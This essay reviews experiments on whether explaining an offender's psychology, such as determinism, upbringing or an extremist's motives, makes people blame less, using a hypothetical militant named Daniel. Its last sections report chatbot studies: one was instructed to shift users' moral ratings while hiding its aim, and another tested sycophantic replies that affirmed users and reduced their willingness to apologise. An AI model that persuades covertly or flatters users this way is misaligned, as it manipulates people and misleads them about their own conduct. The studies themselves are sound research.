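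Such information, like determinism in the case of Harris, gives no reason to excuse one person rather than another. The lawyer Stephen Morse says that excusing a person merely because his behaviour has physical causes is the "fundamental psycholegal error".

It's also unclear what in the texts made people more lenient. They may have concluded that the brain makes every act inevitable. A New Hampshire Public Radio commentary on the research (2014) suggests testing this by having people read about neuroscience that isn't deterministic, which should have a different effect if determinism is responsible.

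Mechanical language may also lead readers to overlook what the offender was thinking. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias uses "bypassing" for the idea that a person's own thoughts and wishes make no difference to what he does. If Daniel's thoughts had been bypassed, he would have fired whatever he believed. Determinism does not imply this. Even if it had been inevitable that Daniel would believe the man was an informer, decide to protect the group, and fire, his belief and decision would still have caused the shot.

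*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a thought experiment in which scientists use a brain-scanning cap to predict your vote with complete accuracy before you are aware of having decided. The writer Sam Harris uses a very similar story to argue that free will is an illusion. But if the cap works by detecting your opinions of the candidates, those opinions still determine your vote, and the scientists simply know them early. The story becomes alarming if you would have voted the same way whatever you thought of the candidates. Perfect prediction is possible in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell whether your opinions determine your vote.

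Many accounts of the mind in cognitive science leave room for a person's reasons. Knobe and Nichols, in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, describe a common picture in which the mind resembles a computer, with states and processes that interact according to general rules. Daniel's belief about the informer can be one of those states. Careless wording can hide the role of such reasons. Mudrik and Maoz, in *Me & My Brain*, criticise neuroscientists for treating the brain and the person as separate subjects, as in "my brain knew before I did". An assistant that wrote "his brain drove him to shoot" would make the same mistake, and would leave the user with only Daniel's brain to blame, rather than Daniel.

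The experiments above give this idea some indirect support. Monterosso and colleagues suggest that physiological explanations reduce blame because they lead people to think of causes without purposes, which would explain why participants called the behaviour "automatic". Allen's participants likewise thought the assault revealed less about the man's character if he had a tumour. However, neither experiment kept the biology the same and varied only whether the text mentioned the person's thoughts.

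Determinism seems to excuse less than philosophers might expect. Tabb and colleagues cite research by Nahmias and others in which people still held agents responsible after learning that their actions were determined. They also describe a proposal by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) that may explain why people's answers vary. On their account, many people say in principle that nobody deserves blame unless he was free to act otherwise, but when a case arouses strong emotions, they are quick to find someone guilty even if his freedom was restricted.

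The user could therefore agree with an assistant's general remarks about brains and free will, then read a detailed report of how the stranger died and still blame Daniel as much as before. Philosophers disagree about which reaction is mistaken. Someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will say that emotion distorted her judgment of the killing. A compatibilist can reply that she made her mistake earlier, when she answered a question about people in general without picturing anyone in particular.

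Reading a few paragraphs may also affect people's views on punishment less than years of study. In *A jury of scientists*, participants read newspaper-style reports about young men who had badly injured a delivery driver in an attempted robbery. Those with a formal education in the biological and behavioural sciences were less likely to choose a punitive sentence. Pleasants had asked for research on this kind of long exposure, but these participants were not randomly assigned to their courses, and people who already dislike harsh punishment may be more drawn to such subjects.

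### Science and one's own misdeeds

People may also be readier to accept a scientific explanation when they need an excuse themselves. Cruz and Mata (2024), in *Self-serving beliefs about science*, asked 124 Portuguese psychology students to describe a good deed and a bad deed, half writing about themselves and half about an acquaintance. All the students then rated from 1 to 9 how far science could explain each deed. Students thought science could explain their own bad deeds (7.08 on average) better than their own good ones (6.31). The averages for an acquaintance's bad and good deeds (6.53 and 6.35) did not differ significantly.

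The article's subtitle, "Science justifies my weaknesses (but not other people's)", goes a little beyond these results. Cruz and Mata tested the gap between bad and good deeds, but report no direct test comparing students' own bad deeds with other people's. Students can also say that science can explain a lie they told without saying that this excuses it.

Cruz and Mata tested that second point in two further experiments. British and American adults recalled something immoral they had done recently, then imagined that scientists had either found or failed to find a reasonable explanation for it. Those who imagined an explanation rated their guilt lower on nine-point scales, at 4.24 versus 5.45 in one experiment and 3.70 versus 5.04 in the other. They were also more inclined to attribute the act to outside causes. Participants were never told what the explanation was, so no particular fact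 about ignorance or difficulty can account for the change. They had themselves called these acts immoral, so the imagined explanation served as an excuse rather than a justification.

This matters most for users who ask about something they did themselves, especially if the assistant tends to validate them. The user who asks about Daniel has less reason to welcome an excuse, unless he is someone close to her, such as her brother. People also seem to make such allowances for their own nation. Cruz and Mata cite research on explanations of the Holocaust in which Israeli participants were more likely to refer to the Germans' evil character, while German participants gave more credence to obedience and situational pressures.

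## Evidence on explaining extremists and hostile groups

Harris shot two boys so that nobody could identify him, and Patrick stabbed someone after an altercation. Neither man's motive gives readers any reason to think he was in the right. But extremists usually believe their violence is justified and can explain why. If an assistant describes what Daniel was thinking, it also has to describe his argument for killing the stranger.

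### Two paths to leniency

Suppose that Daniel's group accuses the government of stealing villagers' land, and accuses informers of helping it. The assistant might give either of these answers:

- "Soldiers had beaten Daniel at a checkpoint, he had no friends outside the group, and for two years he heard no news except from his commander."
- "The government was taking the villagers' land, informers were helping it, and Daniel decided to defend his neighbours."

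The answer about the checkpoint could lead the user to excuse Daniel. Hearing only the commander's version of events for two years would have made it harder for him to find out that the group was wrong, and having no other friends would have given him more to lose by refusing, though neither would make the killing less wrong. The answer about the land could lead her to justify the killing, because it states the group's accusations as facts and presents the shooting as defence. If she believes it, she may see the stranger's death much as she would if Daniel had shot a man who was attacking a child.

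To decide whether Daniel has an excuse, the user needs to know what he could have found out and how hard it was for him to leave. The shooting was justified only if the government was taking the land, the stranger was an informer, and killing him was a permissible way to stop the theft. News reports might confirm the theft, but they probably can't show that the stranger was an informer, and they certainly can't show that killing him was permissible. If the theft is real, an assistant that denied it would be misleading her. But she can blame the government for the theft without blaming Daniel any less for the shooting.

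A single fact, such as the beating at the checkpoint, can also lead a reader down both paths, because it is part of Daniel's history and one of the group's complaints against the army. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *What Motivates Political Violence* describes a theory that people turn to political violence partly to feel recognised and respected. On this theory, humiliation and discrimination make support for violence more likely, and so does the promise of glory, which partly motivated people who joined ISIS. A user who reads only about Daniel's humiliation will probably think better of him than one who reads only about his wish for glory, though both accounts come from the same theory.

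Some explanations do justify what they explain. Pleasants argues that showing an institution is necessary for a tolerably decent way of life also shows that it is justified. Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore explained economic inequality as an incentive that no developed society could do without. When a critic accused them of justifying inequality, Davis replied that they had only explained it, a reply Pleasants calls naive or disingenuous. Pleasants is writing about institutions, but extremists make a similar argument when they say that only violence works. If the assistant wrote that Daniel's group had no other way to make itself heard, it would supply part of a justification, even if it added that it was only explaining.

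### Explaining and teaching about genocide

Pleasants thinks crimes like the Holocaust clearly cannot be justified, so the dispute about explaining them is over whether explanation excuses them. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who had survived a concentration camp, tried to understand the prisoners but avoided studying the minds of the SS because he feared that full understanding might come close to forgiveness. Philip Zimbardo, known for the Stanford Prison experiment, insisted that understanding the situation a wrongdoer was in does not absolve the wrongdoer. Fiske likewise warned, in an article on extremism, that "understanding is not condoning".

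Arthur Miller disagreed, and in 2016 he called the partial exoneration of perpetrators "a direct implication of situationism", the view that situations explain much of what people do. Yet in his earlier experiment, readers of a situational explanation did not draw this implication when they judged the perpetrators.

Pleasants suspects that his course on genocide made some students more lenient, but he did not measure this. Researchers could test it by asking students before and after such a course how wrong the killings were and how much the killers were to blame, and asking the same questions of students waiting to take it.

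### Rational and irrational terrorists

Experiments on terrorism have more often measured what people want done about terrorists than how much they blame them. Pronin, Kennedy and Butsch (2006), in *Bombing versus negotiating*, ran two experiments in which participants read descriptions of how terrorists make decisions, some of them in supposed news reports. The descriptions presented the terrorists as either rational and objective or irrational and biased. Participants who read about irrational terrorists were more likely to favour military action and less likely to favour diplomacy.

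Policy preferences differ from blame. A government may negotiate with people it considers murderers because it expects them to keep an agreement, and a voter may want to bomb people he thinks too deluded to be fully responsible. Pronin and colleagues also found that participants' beliefs about the terrorists' capacity for reason explained the effect, while their feelings towards the terrorists did not. So the descriptions could have changed which policy people preferred without making anyone more or less angry.

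If the assistant describes Daniel as brainwashed, the user may excuse him somewhat but also conclude that nobody can talk to people like him. The genetic explanation of Patrick's violence similarly made readers doubt his self-control, though it did not clearly shorten his sentence in the first two experiments. If the assistant instead describes Daniel as weighing costs and benefits, the user might be more willing to negotiate with his group while still blaming him just as much.

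Changing people's beliefs about terrorists' motives does not always change the policies they support. In *Motives Don't Matter?* (2020), Canetti, Gubler and Zeitzoff found that Israelis and Americans who thought hatred drove terrorists supported much harsher measures than those who thought terrorists lacked opportunities, economic or otherwise. Telling participants what experts supposedly knew about the terrorists' true motives changed their beliefs about those motives, but did not appear to change their support for counterterrorism policy.

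The two teams tested different beliefs, so their results don't contradict each other. A terrorist may be rational or irrational, whether driven by hatred or by a lack of opportunities. Newman and Bakina's research suggests that the correlation Canetti and colleagues found may arise because people who already want harsh measures find hatred a more convincing motive.

### Grievances and suffering

*Understanding the Motives for Terrorism* (Leder, Schlegel and Schütz, 2021) tested an explanation much like the assistant's answer about the stolen land. Participants in Germany read about the December 2016 attack in which a man drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market, killing 12 people and injuring 55, and watched a short news video without sound. Some then read a passage that attributed terrorism to conditions such as poverty, exclusion and political grievances, and suggested that others either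 intend these conditions or passively allow them. The passage ended by describing terrorism as, for some minorities, "the only way to raise awareness of their social problems".

The passage gives no information about the driver's own life, so it contains little that would excuse him in particular. Its last sentence makes a claim of necessity, which can turn an explanation into a justification. Leder and colleagues took the text from the experiment they were repeating, in which Fischer and colleagues had used it to convey terrorists' motives.

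Fischer and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each. Participants who read about the terrorists' motives felt less threatened than those who read only about an attack, with a d of about 0.7 in both experiments, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the second. Leder and colleagues recruited 188 people for a preregistered study and replicated the earlier findings only in part. They concluded that there was no convincing evidence that understanding terrorists' motives makes people feel less threatened or upset, but their results suggested that it may affect whether people want to retaliate.

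They measured this wish with general questions, such as whether violence is a justified response to violence and whether participants would favour military intervention abroad after an attack on their own country. None of the questions was about how much the driver was to blame. To check that participants understood the motives, the researchers asked questions such as "How much sense do terrorist attacks make to you?" A participant might give a high rating because she can see what drives terrorists, or because she thinks their attacks are reasonable.

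Kuleshnyk's doctoral experiment, *Perceptions of, and Attitudes Towards, Terrorists as a Function of Offender Suffering* (1996), came closer to measuring leniency towards an individual. 248 students read a report of an invented terrorist attack and answered questions about the terrorist and the punishment. Versions of the report differed in the terrorist's gender, whether the terrorist had suffered before or during the crime, and whether the suffering was relevant to the crime, irrelevant, or absent.

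Kuleshnyk expected students to treat a terrorist more favourably if the terrorist's suffering was relevant and happened close in time to the attack, and less favourably if it was irrelevant and happened in childhood. The results generally did not confirm this. If the groups were equal in size, about 83 students read each of the versions with relevant, irrelevant and no suffering. That would usually be enough to detect a medium effect on punishment, but not a small one. Some results of later analyses fitted an "abuse excuse", but those analyses also included many other variables, such as the students' sex, race and politics, so a few such results could easily have arisen by chance.

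Gill's distinction between a life history and a sob story may help explain the general lack of effect. A terrorist's suffering may arouse pity without showing how he came to believe in killing for a cause. Or an offender's history may affect readers less when he is a terrorist. Kuleshnyk's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it did not include an ordinary murderer with the same history.

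### Mental illness or politics

People often argue about whether a killer was a terrorist or mentally ill. In *‘Terrorist’ or ‘Mentally Ill’*, Noor, Kteily and colleagues tested how much the answer matters. In their third study, 509 Americans read about "Mr A.", a student charged with violence against members of the public. One group read that his medical records showed bipolar disorder and antidepressant use. Another read that police records showed heavy involvement in campus political gatherings. A third read nothing about his motives.

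Participants rated their support for jailing Mr A. and for counselling him on seven-point scales. The researchers measured punitiveness by subtracting the counselling rating from the jail rating. Participants who read about his mental illness averaged −0.60, meaning they preferred counselling, while those who read about his politics averaged 0.04, meaning they supported the two about equally (d = 0.25 for the difference between groups).

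The difference could reflect medical need as well as blame. People have a reason to offer treatment to a man with bipolar disorder, however much they blame him. Participants in the brain tumour experiment likewise moved the offender from prison to hospital without shortening his total confinement. The main comparison was also between two explanations, so it doesn't show whether the illness made participants more lenient or the politics made them harsher.

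The political explanation described no grievance, so participants could not have come to sympathise with the cause. But those who read it thought Mr A. less typical of Americans (d = 0.32) and more likely to be Muslim (d = 0.22), although the description mentioned no religion. These differences appeared among participants who identified strongly with the United States, but not among those who identified weakly. A user who learns of Daniel's political motives may similarly start to see him as a foreigner, which could make her less willing to excuse him.

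Noor and colleagues also studied two real attacks whose motives were still unclear. On the day of the Brexit referendum in June 2016, they asked 190 British adults about Thomas Mair, who had murdered the pro-Remain politician Jo Cox a week earlier. Leave supporters were more inclined than Remain supporters to attribute the murder to mental illness rather than terrorism (d = 0.50). Leave supporters wanted to punish Mair only slightly less (60 compared with 65 out of 100), and the difference was not statistically significant.

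The other attack took place in the German town of Ansbach in July 2016, when Mohammad Daleel, a Syrian refugee, blew himself up outside a music festival and injured 15 people. Among 278 Germans, supporters of immigration were more inclined than opponents to attribute the attack to mental illness (d = 0.66), the more forgiving explanation. People in both countries seem to have chosen the explanation that least damaged their own political position.

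Users might therefore prefer to hear that Daniel was disturbed if they want to protect his cause, and that he was a committed fighter if they oppose it. Both explanations could be partly right, since a man can be ill and also act on political beliefs. The questions in these two studies treated mental illness and terrorism as opposites, so participants had little chance to say that both applied.

### Stories about political opponents

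Alam and Gill (2024), in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, took the kind of life history Gill had tested with offenders and applied it to ordinary political opponents. In four experiments, Democrats read about Sabrina, a 19-year-old Republican raised in an Evangelical Christian home, or Republicans read about Sabrina, a 19-year-old Democrat raised in a "liberal bubble". The text added that every person's beliefs come from family, upbringing and experience, and that new experiences can change them. The comparison groups answered the questions without reading anything.

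The first two experiments measured how cold participants felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading the text lowered coldness from 82 to 79 among about 700 Democrats (d = 0.19) and from 70 to 65 among about 650 Republicans (d = 0.20). These effects are small. A randomly chosen reader of the text would feel warmer than a randomly chosen non-reader about 56% of the time.

The other two experiments, with about 400 people each, measured separate emotions on scales from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the average without the text and then with it.

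| Emotion | Democrats towards Republicans | Republicans towards Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 1.69, 1.94 (significant) | 2.20, 2.22 |
| Anger | 3.39, 3.15 | 2.71, 2.41 (significant) |
| Disgust | 3.24, 2.95 | 2.67, 2.28 (significant) |
| Contempt | 2.57, 2.49 | 2.28, 2.11 (significant) |
| Disapproval | 4.24, 4.15 | 3.89, 3.57 (significant) |
| Disappointment | 3.95, 4.03 | 3.69, 3.50 |
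| Hatred | 2.80, 2.66 | 2.14, 2.00 |

Alam and Gill conclude that the text made Democrats more compassionate and Republicans less hostile. This contrast between the parties may be weaker than it looks. Anger fell by similar amounts, 0.24 points among Democrats and 0.30 among Republicans, but only the Republican drop was statistically significant. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The drop in Republicans' contempt would not have been significant under the usual two-tailed test.

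Democrats who read the text had stronger doubts that Republicans had freely shaped who they became, and these doubts partly accounted for their warmer feelings. Republicans' feelings did not depend on such doubts. In the last experiment, the text weakened Republicans' belief that Democrats had controlled who they became, but this belief was unrelated to how angry or disgusted the Republicans were. Something else in the text may have affected them, such as the reminder that people can change. Everyone who read about Sabrina also read that reminder, so the experiments can't separate the reminder's effect from that of reading about her.

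An earlier experiment by Gill, Alam and Nagelhout used a better comparison. Participants read a nasty tweet in which a political opponent attacked their views, along with either her life history or bland facts about her, such as being from Denver and disliking cold winters. Those who read her life history wrote less hostile replies, so it had an effect beyond telling people more about her.

Other methods besides explanation can warm people towards opponents, and some may work better. Alam and Gill describe a tournament of 25 attempts to reduce partisan animosity, in which the most effective showed people with opposing views working together and talking over a drink. They also cite research in which people disliked opponents less after considering good arguments for the opponents' positions, or after coming to see them as moved by love of their own group instead of hatred of others. An assistant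 could likewise describe Daniel as a man who loved his neighbours. That would be a reason explanation that doesn't mention his childhood, and it could make both him and his cause more attractive.

### Why opponents are a weak stand-in for killers

In their 2026 review, Alam and Gill argue that partisan animosity is a form of blame. They point out that partisans mostly blame opponents for their beliefs and intentions, because they see very little of what tens of millions of strangers do. Philosophers agree that people often blame each other in this way, as when someone asks a friend how he could believe such a thing.

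If that is right, Sabrina's life story explains exactly what her opponents hold against her. Daniel's indoctrination explains how he came to believe in his cause, but the user blames him mainly for shooting a man. Many people could share his beliefs and never shoot anyone, so even a complete account of how he acquired them would not explain why he decided to fire.

People who come to feel warmer towards political opponents are also more likely to be correcting a mistake than people who come to feel warmer towards a wrongdoer. In a survey that Alam and Gill cite, people guessed that 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2 per cent. Anyone who resents a party because of such mistakes has good reason to resent it less, but the user who thinks that Daniel killed a man is not making a comparable mistake.

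The sizes of these effects are also hard to apply to Daniel's case. Sabrina's story had to change feelings towards a whole party, which may be harder than changing feelings towards her alone. Harris's life history lowered outrage at Harris himself, by about half a standard deviation. Like Harris, Daniel is one man who committed a murder, but like Sabrina he belongs to a side, and readers who support or oppose that side may resist or welcome his story for that reason.

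An explanation of one extremist can also change how people see everyone on his side. In the German study, people who attributed Daleel's attack to terrorism rather than illness tended to favour harsher treatment of migrants and refugees in general. Alam and Gill suggest encouraging people to direct blame at the individuals who deserve it. Democrats, for example, might blame Donald Trump and the rioters of 6 January 2021 but place very little blame on most other Republicans. In Daniel's case, that would mean holding him and his commander responsible for the killing without blaming villagers who also lost their land.

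## Experiments in which chatbots changed moral judgments

In the experiments described so far, people read explanations by psychologists, lawyers or researchers, or wrote their own. An assistant's explanation differs because it answers a question the user has just asked, and the user can keep asking. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether such an explanation changes how much people blame a third person. Researchers could compare people who had asked an assistant about Daniel with people who knew only the bare facts. They could also show a third group the assistant's answers under a psychologist's name, to see whether it matters that an AI wrote them.

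Existing experiments do not vary whether an AI assistant explains a wrongdoer's psychology. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), for example, participants could punish someone who had behaved selfishly after taking advice from an AI or another person, and they divided responsibility between the adviser and the person advised. The AI in that experiment contributed to the selfish act, whereas the assistant that explains Daniel's crime had no part in it.

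### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

The experiment closest to the user's situation is in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong read eight one-sentence descriptions of other people's behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each act was and how much punishment the person deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it replied in text, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what the person had done and tried to change the participant's immorality rating. For the other four, it made small talk, for instance about whether the participant preferred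 dogs or cats.

The chatbot was instructed to lower a participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. To lower a rating, it was supposed to bring up mitigating factors such as "motivation and situational pressure", what the person being judged hadn't known, and whether the harm could be undone. To raise one, it was to bring up foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role, and alternatives they had neglected. In both cases, it had to sound neutral, end each turn with a question, and never reveal its aim.

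Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again. The table shows their average ratings. The rows for 26 people include only the participants whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions, based on their earlier ratings.

| Rating | Before the chat | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality, chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Immorality, small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
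| Immorality, chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Punishment, chatbot pushed for leniency (26 people) | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |

After the chats that pushed for leniency, participants rated the acts about half a point less immoral, and the drop was still there two weeks later. They didn't choose significantly less punishment. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and because people judge punishment separately from how wrong an act was.

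Participants in this experiment rated immorality and punishment, but not blame. Pressure from her family might partly excuse the manager without making favouritism any less wrong. Participants who thought so could express this only through the immorality or punishment rating, and only the immorality rating fell. Participants may have excused the manager, or they may have decided that promoting a relative isn't so bad. The chatbot's instructions encouraged both judgments, since they covered the person's motives and pressures, which bear on excuse, and whether the harm can be undone, which bears on how serious the act was.

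### Did the participants follow the chatbot?

The chatbot tried to lower only high ratings, so some of the drop could have come from regression to the mean. Ratings vary partly by chance, and someone who gives an act an unusually high rating will probably give it a lower one next time, with or without a chatbot.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by looking at high ratings that participants had given before small talk. These hardly changed over the five-minute chat, while the ratings the chatbot was trying to lower fell, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. The two-week result is less secure, because by then the small-talk ratings had fallen too, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about where they were. Teng and colleagues read this as a sign that the persuasion had lasted, but it could also mean that the gap between the two sets of ratings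 was closing. Comparing the total fall in each set over the two weeks would help settle this, but their check compares only the change after the second rating.

This check doesn't address another problem. Except when the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Discussing an act for five minutes might make anyone's opinion more moderate, whichever side the chatbot takes, and participants who chatted about dogs and cats didn't discuss the act. So the experiment is good evidence that a conversation about a wrong can change how people rate it, but weaker evidence that their ratings move in the direction the chatbot pushes. Choosing that direction at random for every act would have settled this.

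The sample is also small. Among the 26 people in both conditions, the falls in immorality ratings only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.032 right after the chat and 0.048 at the follow-up), though they were clearer among all 47. Teng and colleagues picked mild acts from a larger set because people in a pilot study had rated them near the middle of the scale, where ratings can move in either direction. Most people would rate Daniel's crime at or near 9, and shifting that rating would probably take more than five minutes.

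The main difference between this chatbot and an ordinary assistant is that this one was meant to persuade. A user who asks why Daniel shot a man wants an explanation, and the assistant normally has no instruction to make her more lenient. However, its answer may contain much of what Teng's chatbot used, such as situational pressure (the commander's pistol) and ignorance (Daniel didn't know the story about the informer was a lie). If the answer leaves out the foreseeable harm and the alternatives he neglected, she will hear a case for leniency that nobody intended to make.

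Teng's participants thought up considerations as well as reading them, because the chatbot asked for the reasons behind their rating and kept asking more questions. That makes them more like the people in Miller's experiments who produced explanations, and became more lenient, than like those who only read one.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because they found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. This is indirect evidence at best, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them. It would be worth asking participants directly whether they noticed, because, as Pleasants observed about explanations, people who notice that something is making them more lenient can decide whether it should.

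### Advice with and without reasons

If the user becomes more lenient after a conversation about Daniel, the assistant's reasons may have convinced her, or she may just have adopted its verdict. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) separated these possibilities in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Their 1,269 American participants considered a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant read short advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then decided whether pushing the stranger would be right. Some of the advice included several sentences of argument, and the rest gave only a recommendation. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an unnamed "moral advisor" and the rest to ChatGPT.

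The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and direction of advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for the sacrifice | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against it | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, for the sacrifice | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against it | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Including an argument made no significant difference in any row, even though participants who saw one found the advice more plausible. Participants thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral advisor but followed its advice about as often.

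Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful choice, then find reasons for having taken it. They point out that participants who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, though the words were identical. On their account, the ChatGPT group couldn't tell themselves that they had deferred to an authority, so they told themselves that the advice made sense. In the published version, *Justification optional*, Krügel and colleagues say only that advice might offer such an escape.

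Every participant in the experiment received advice, so the table shows the difference between the judgments of people given opposite recommendations, but not how much either recommendation changed them. But in other research most people think it wrong to push the stranger, so the advice in favour of pushing probably changed people's judgments a lot. The ChatGPT answers date from December 2022, and Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

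An assistant might end its account of Daniel's life by remarking that it is hard to blame someone in his position. If people treat that remark as Krügel's participants treated advice, it could affect the user more than the rest of the account. The mock juries on Harris provide weak support for this, since the life history had already lowered outrage and a fellow student's arguments for leniency lowered it only a little further.

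People may rely on advice more when they are unsure. Few users need help deciding whether it was wrong to shoot a man for being an informer, but they may be readier to accept the assistant's view on the harder question of how much to blame a 22-year-old who did it under pressure. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues found some support for this in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026). They asked 130 Japanese adults about two trolley dilemmas, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite answer. About a third switched sides on each dilemma (32 and 37 per cent), and people who had been less confident or had found the question harder were more likely to switch. Trust in AI made no difference. Since everyone saw counterarguments, we can't tell how many people would have changed their answer just from being asked again.

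### Chatbots with a moral theory

An assistant could also influence the user through the kind of moral reasoning it favours. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from rules that forbid certain acts regardless of their benefits (deontology), and the other from which act would produce the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 again on their own.

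Someone who refuses to harm one person to save five might be following a rule, or might just doubt that the harm would do enough good. To separate these, the researchers used dilemmas of two kinds. In ten of them the harm does a great deal of good, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten it does too little good, and both theories reject it. Let *I* be the share of harmful acts that a participant rejects when the theories disagree, and *C* the share she rejects when they agree. The usual formulas are then

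utilitarian score *U* = *C* − *I*

deontological score *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*).

A participant who rejects nine out of ten acts that do little good, and six out of ten that do a lot, has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. She pays some attention to consequences but mostly refuses to do harm. (If somebody's answers are perfectly utilitarian, *U* is 1 and the formula for *D* divides by zero, so the researchers had to leave out a few such people.)

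After the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher deontological scores (d = 0.90) and lower utilitarian scores (d = 0.98) than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, though Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

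A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores (d = 0.77) and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). This is better evidence than Teng's that chatbots shift people's moral judgments, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random rather than according to what people already thought.

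The participants also rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, though the chatbots had not argued for or against any of them. Mediation analysis linked the rise in deontological scores to lower support for nearly all the policies. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who are anxious not to do wrong prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect. As with James's life story, the second step of the analysis, here the link between deontological scores and policy support, is only a correlation.

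All of these dilemmas are about what someone ought to do, whereas the user is asking about a man who has already acted. The experiments therefore bear more on justification than on excuse. If the assistant weighs the stranger's death against the villagers whom an informer might have betrayed, it encourages her to judge the killing by its consequences, and she may become more willing to think it was justified. A chatbot can also make people stricter, since those who talked to the rule-based chatbot rejected more harmful acts than those who had talked to nobody.

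### Listing what the person could have done

An AI model can also lead people to blame someone more without making an argument. In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger asked people to consider what an agent could have done and then judge how much the agent was to blame. Participants who considered options generated by a language model blamed the agent more than those who came up with their own. The researchers attribute this to the model producing a wider and rather different set of options than people, who tend to think of a few standard ones.

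This result comes from a conference abstract that gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so it is only weak evidence for now. It is consistent with earlier research that didn't involve AI. In *The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions*, people led to think about what a perpetrator could have done differently held the perpetrator more responsible than people led to think about what the victim could have done differently.

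The user may find it hard to think of anything Daniel could have done once the commander had put the pistol in his hand. An assistant could suggest that he might have fired wide, said he felt ill, or slipped away from the group the week before. She would then probably blame him more, because she would be surer that he had a choice. Whether the extra blame is fair depends on how realistic those options were. Firing wide wasn't much of a choice if the commander shot anyone who did it, and a model with no information about the group can't determine whether he did. Blaming Daniel more for not taking an option he never had is as much a mistake as being lenient because of a childhood that was made up.

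### When the user is the wrongdoer

Many people ask an assistant about something wrong they have done. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 Americans on the effects of an assistant taking the user's side.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone who had posted on a Reddit forum to ask whether they had behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose four quarrels in which forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either a reply that affirmed what they had done or one that agreed with the forum users. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

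In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title). The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time.

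The figures show how much higher or lower the average rating was with affirming replies than with disapproving ones.

| Experiment | How right they thought they were | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone of the reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who read an affirming one. Participants nonetheless rated the affirming replies as better and were more inclined to use the affirming chatbot again.

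The effects were smaller in the live chats, as one would expect, since people had lived with these conflicts and already had opinions about them. The readers of the Reddit quarrels had only just learned what they had supposedly done.

An affirming reply tells the user that she did nothing wrong, which justifies her conduct rather than excusing it. Participants' ratings of how right they were also measure justification. Willingness to repair is closer to accountability, since a person who apologises accepts that she must answer to the other person. The live chats reduced this willingness about half as much as they increased participants' belief that they had been right.

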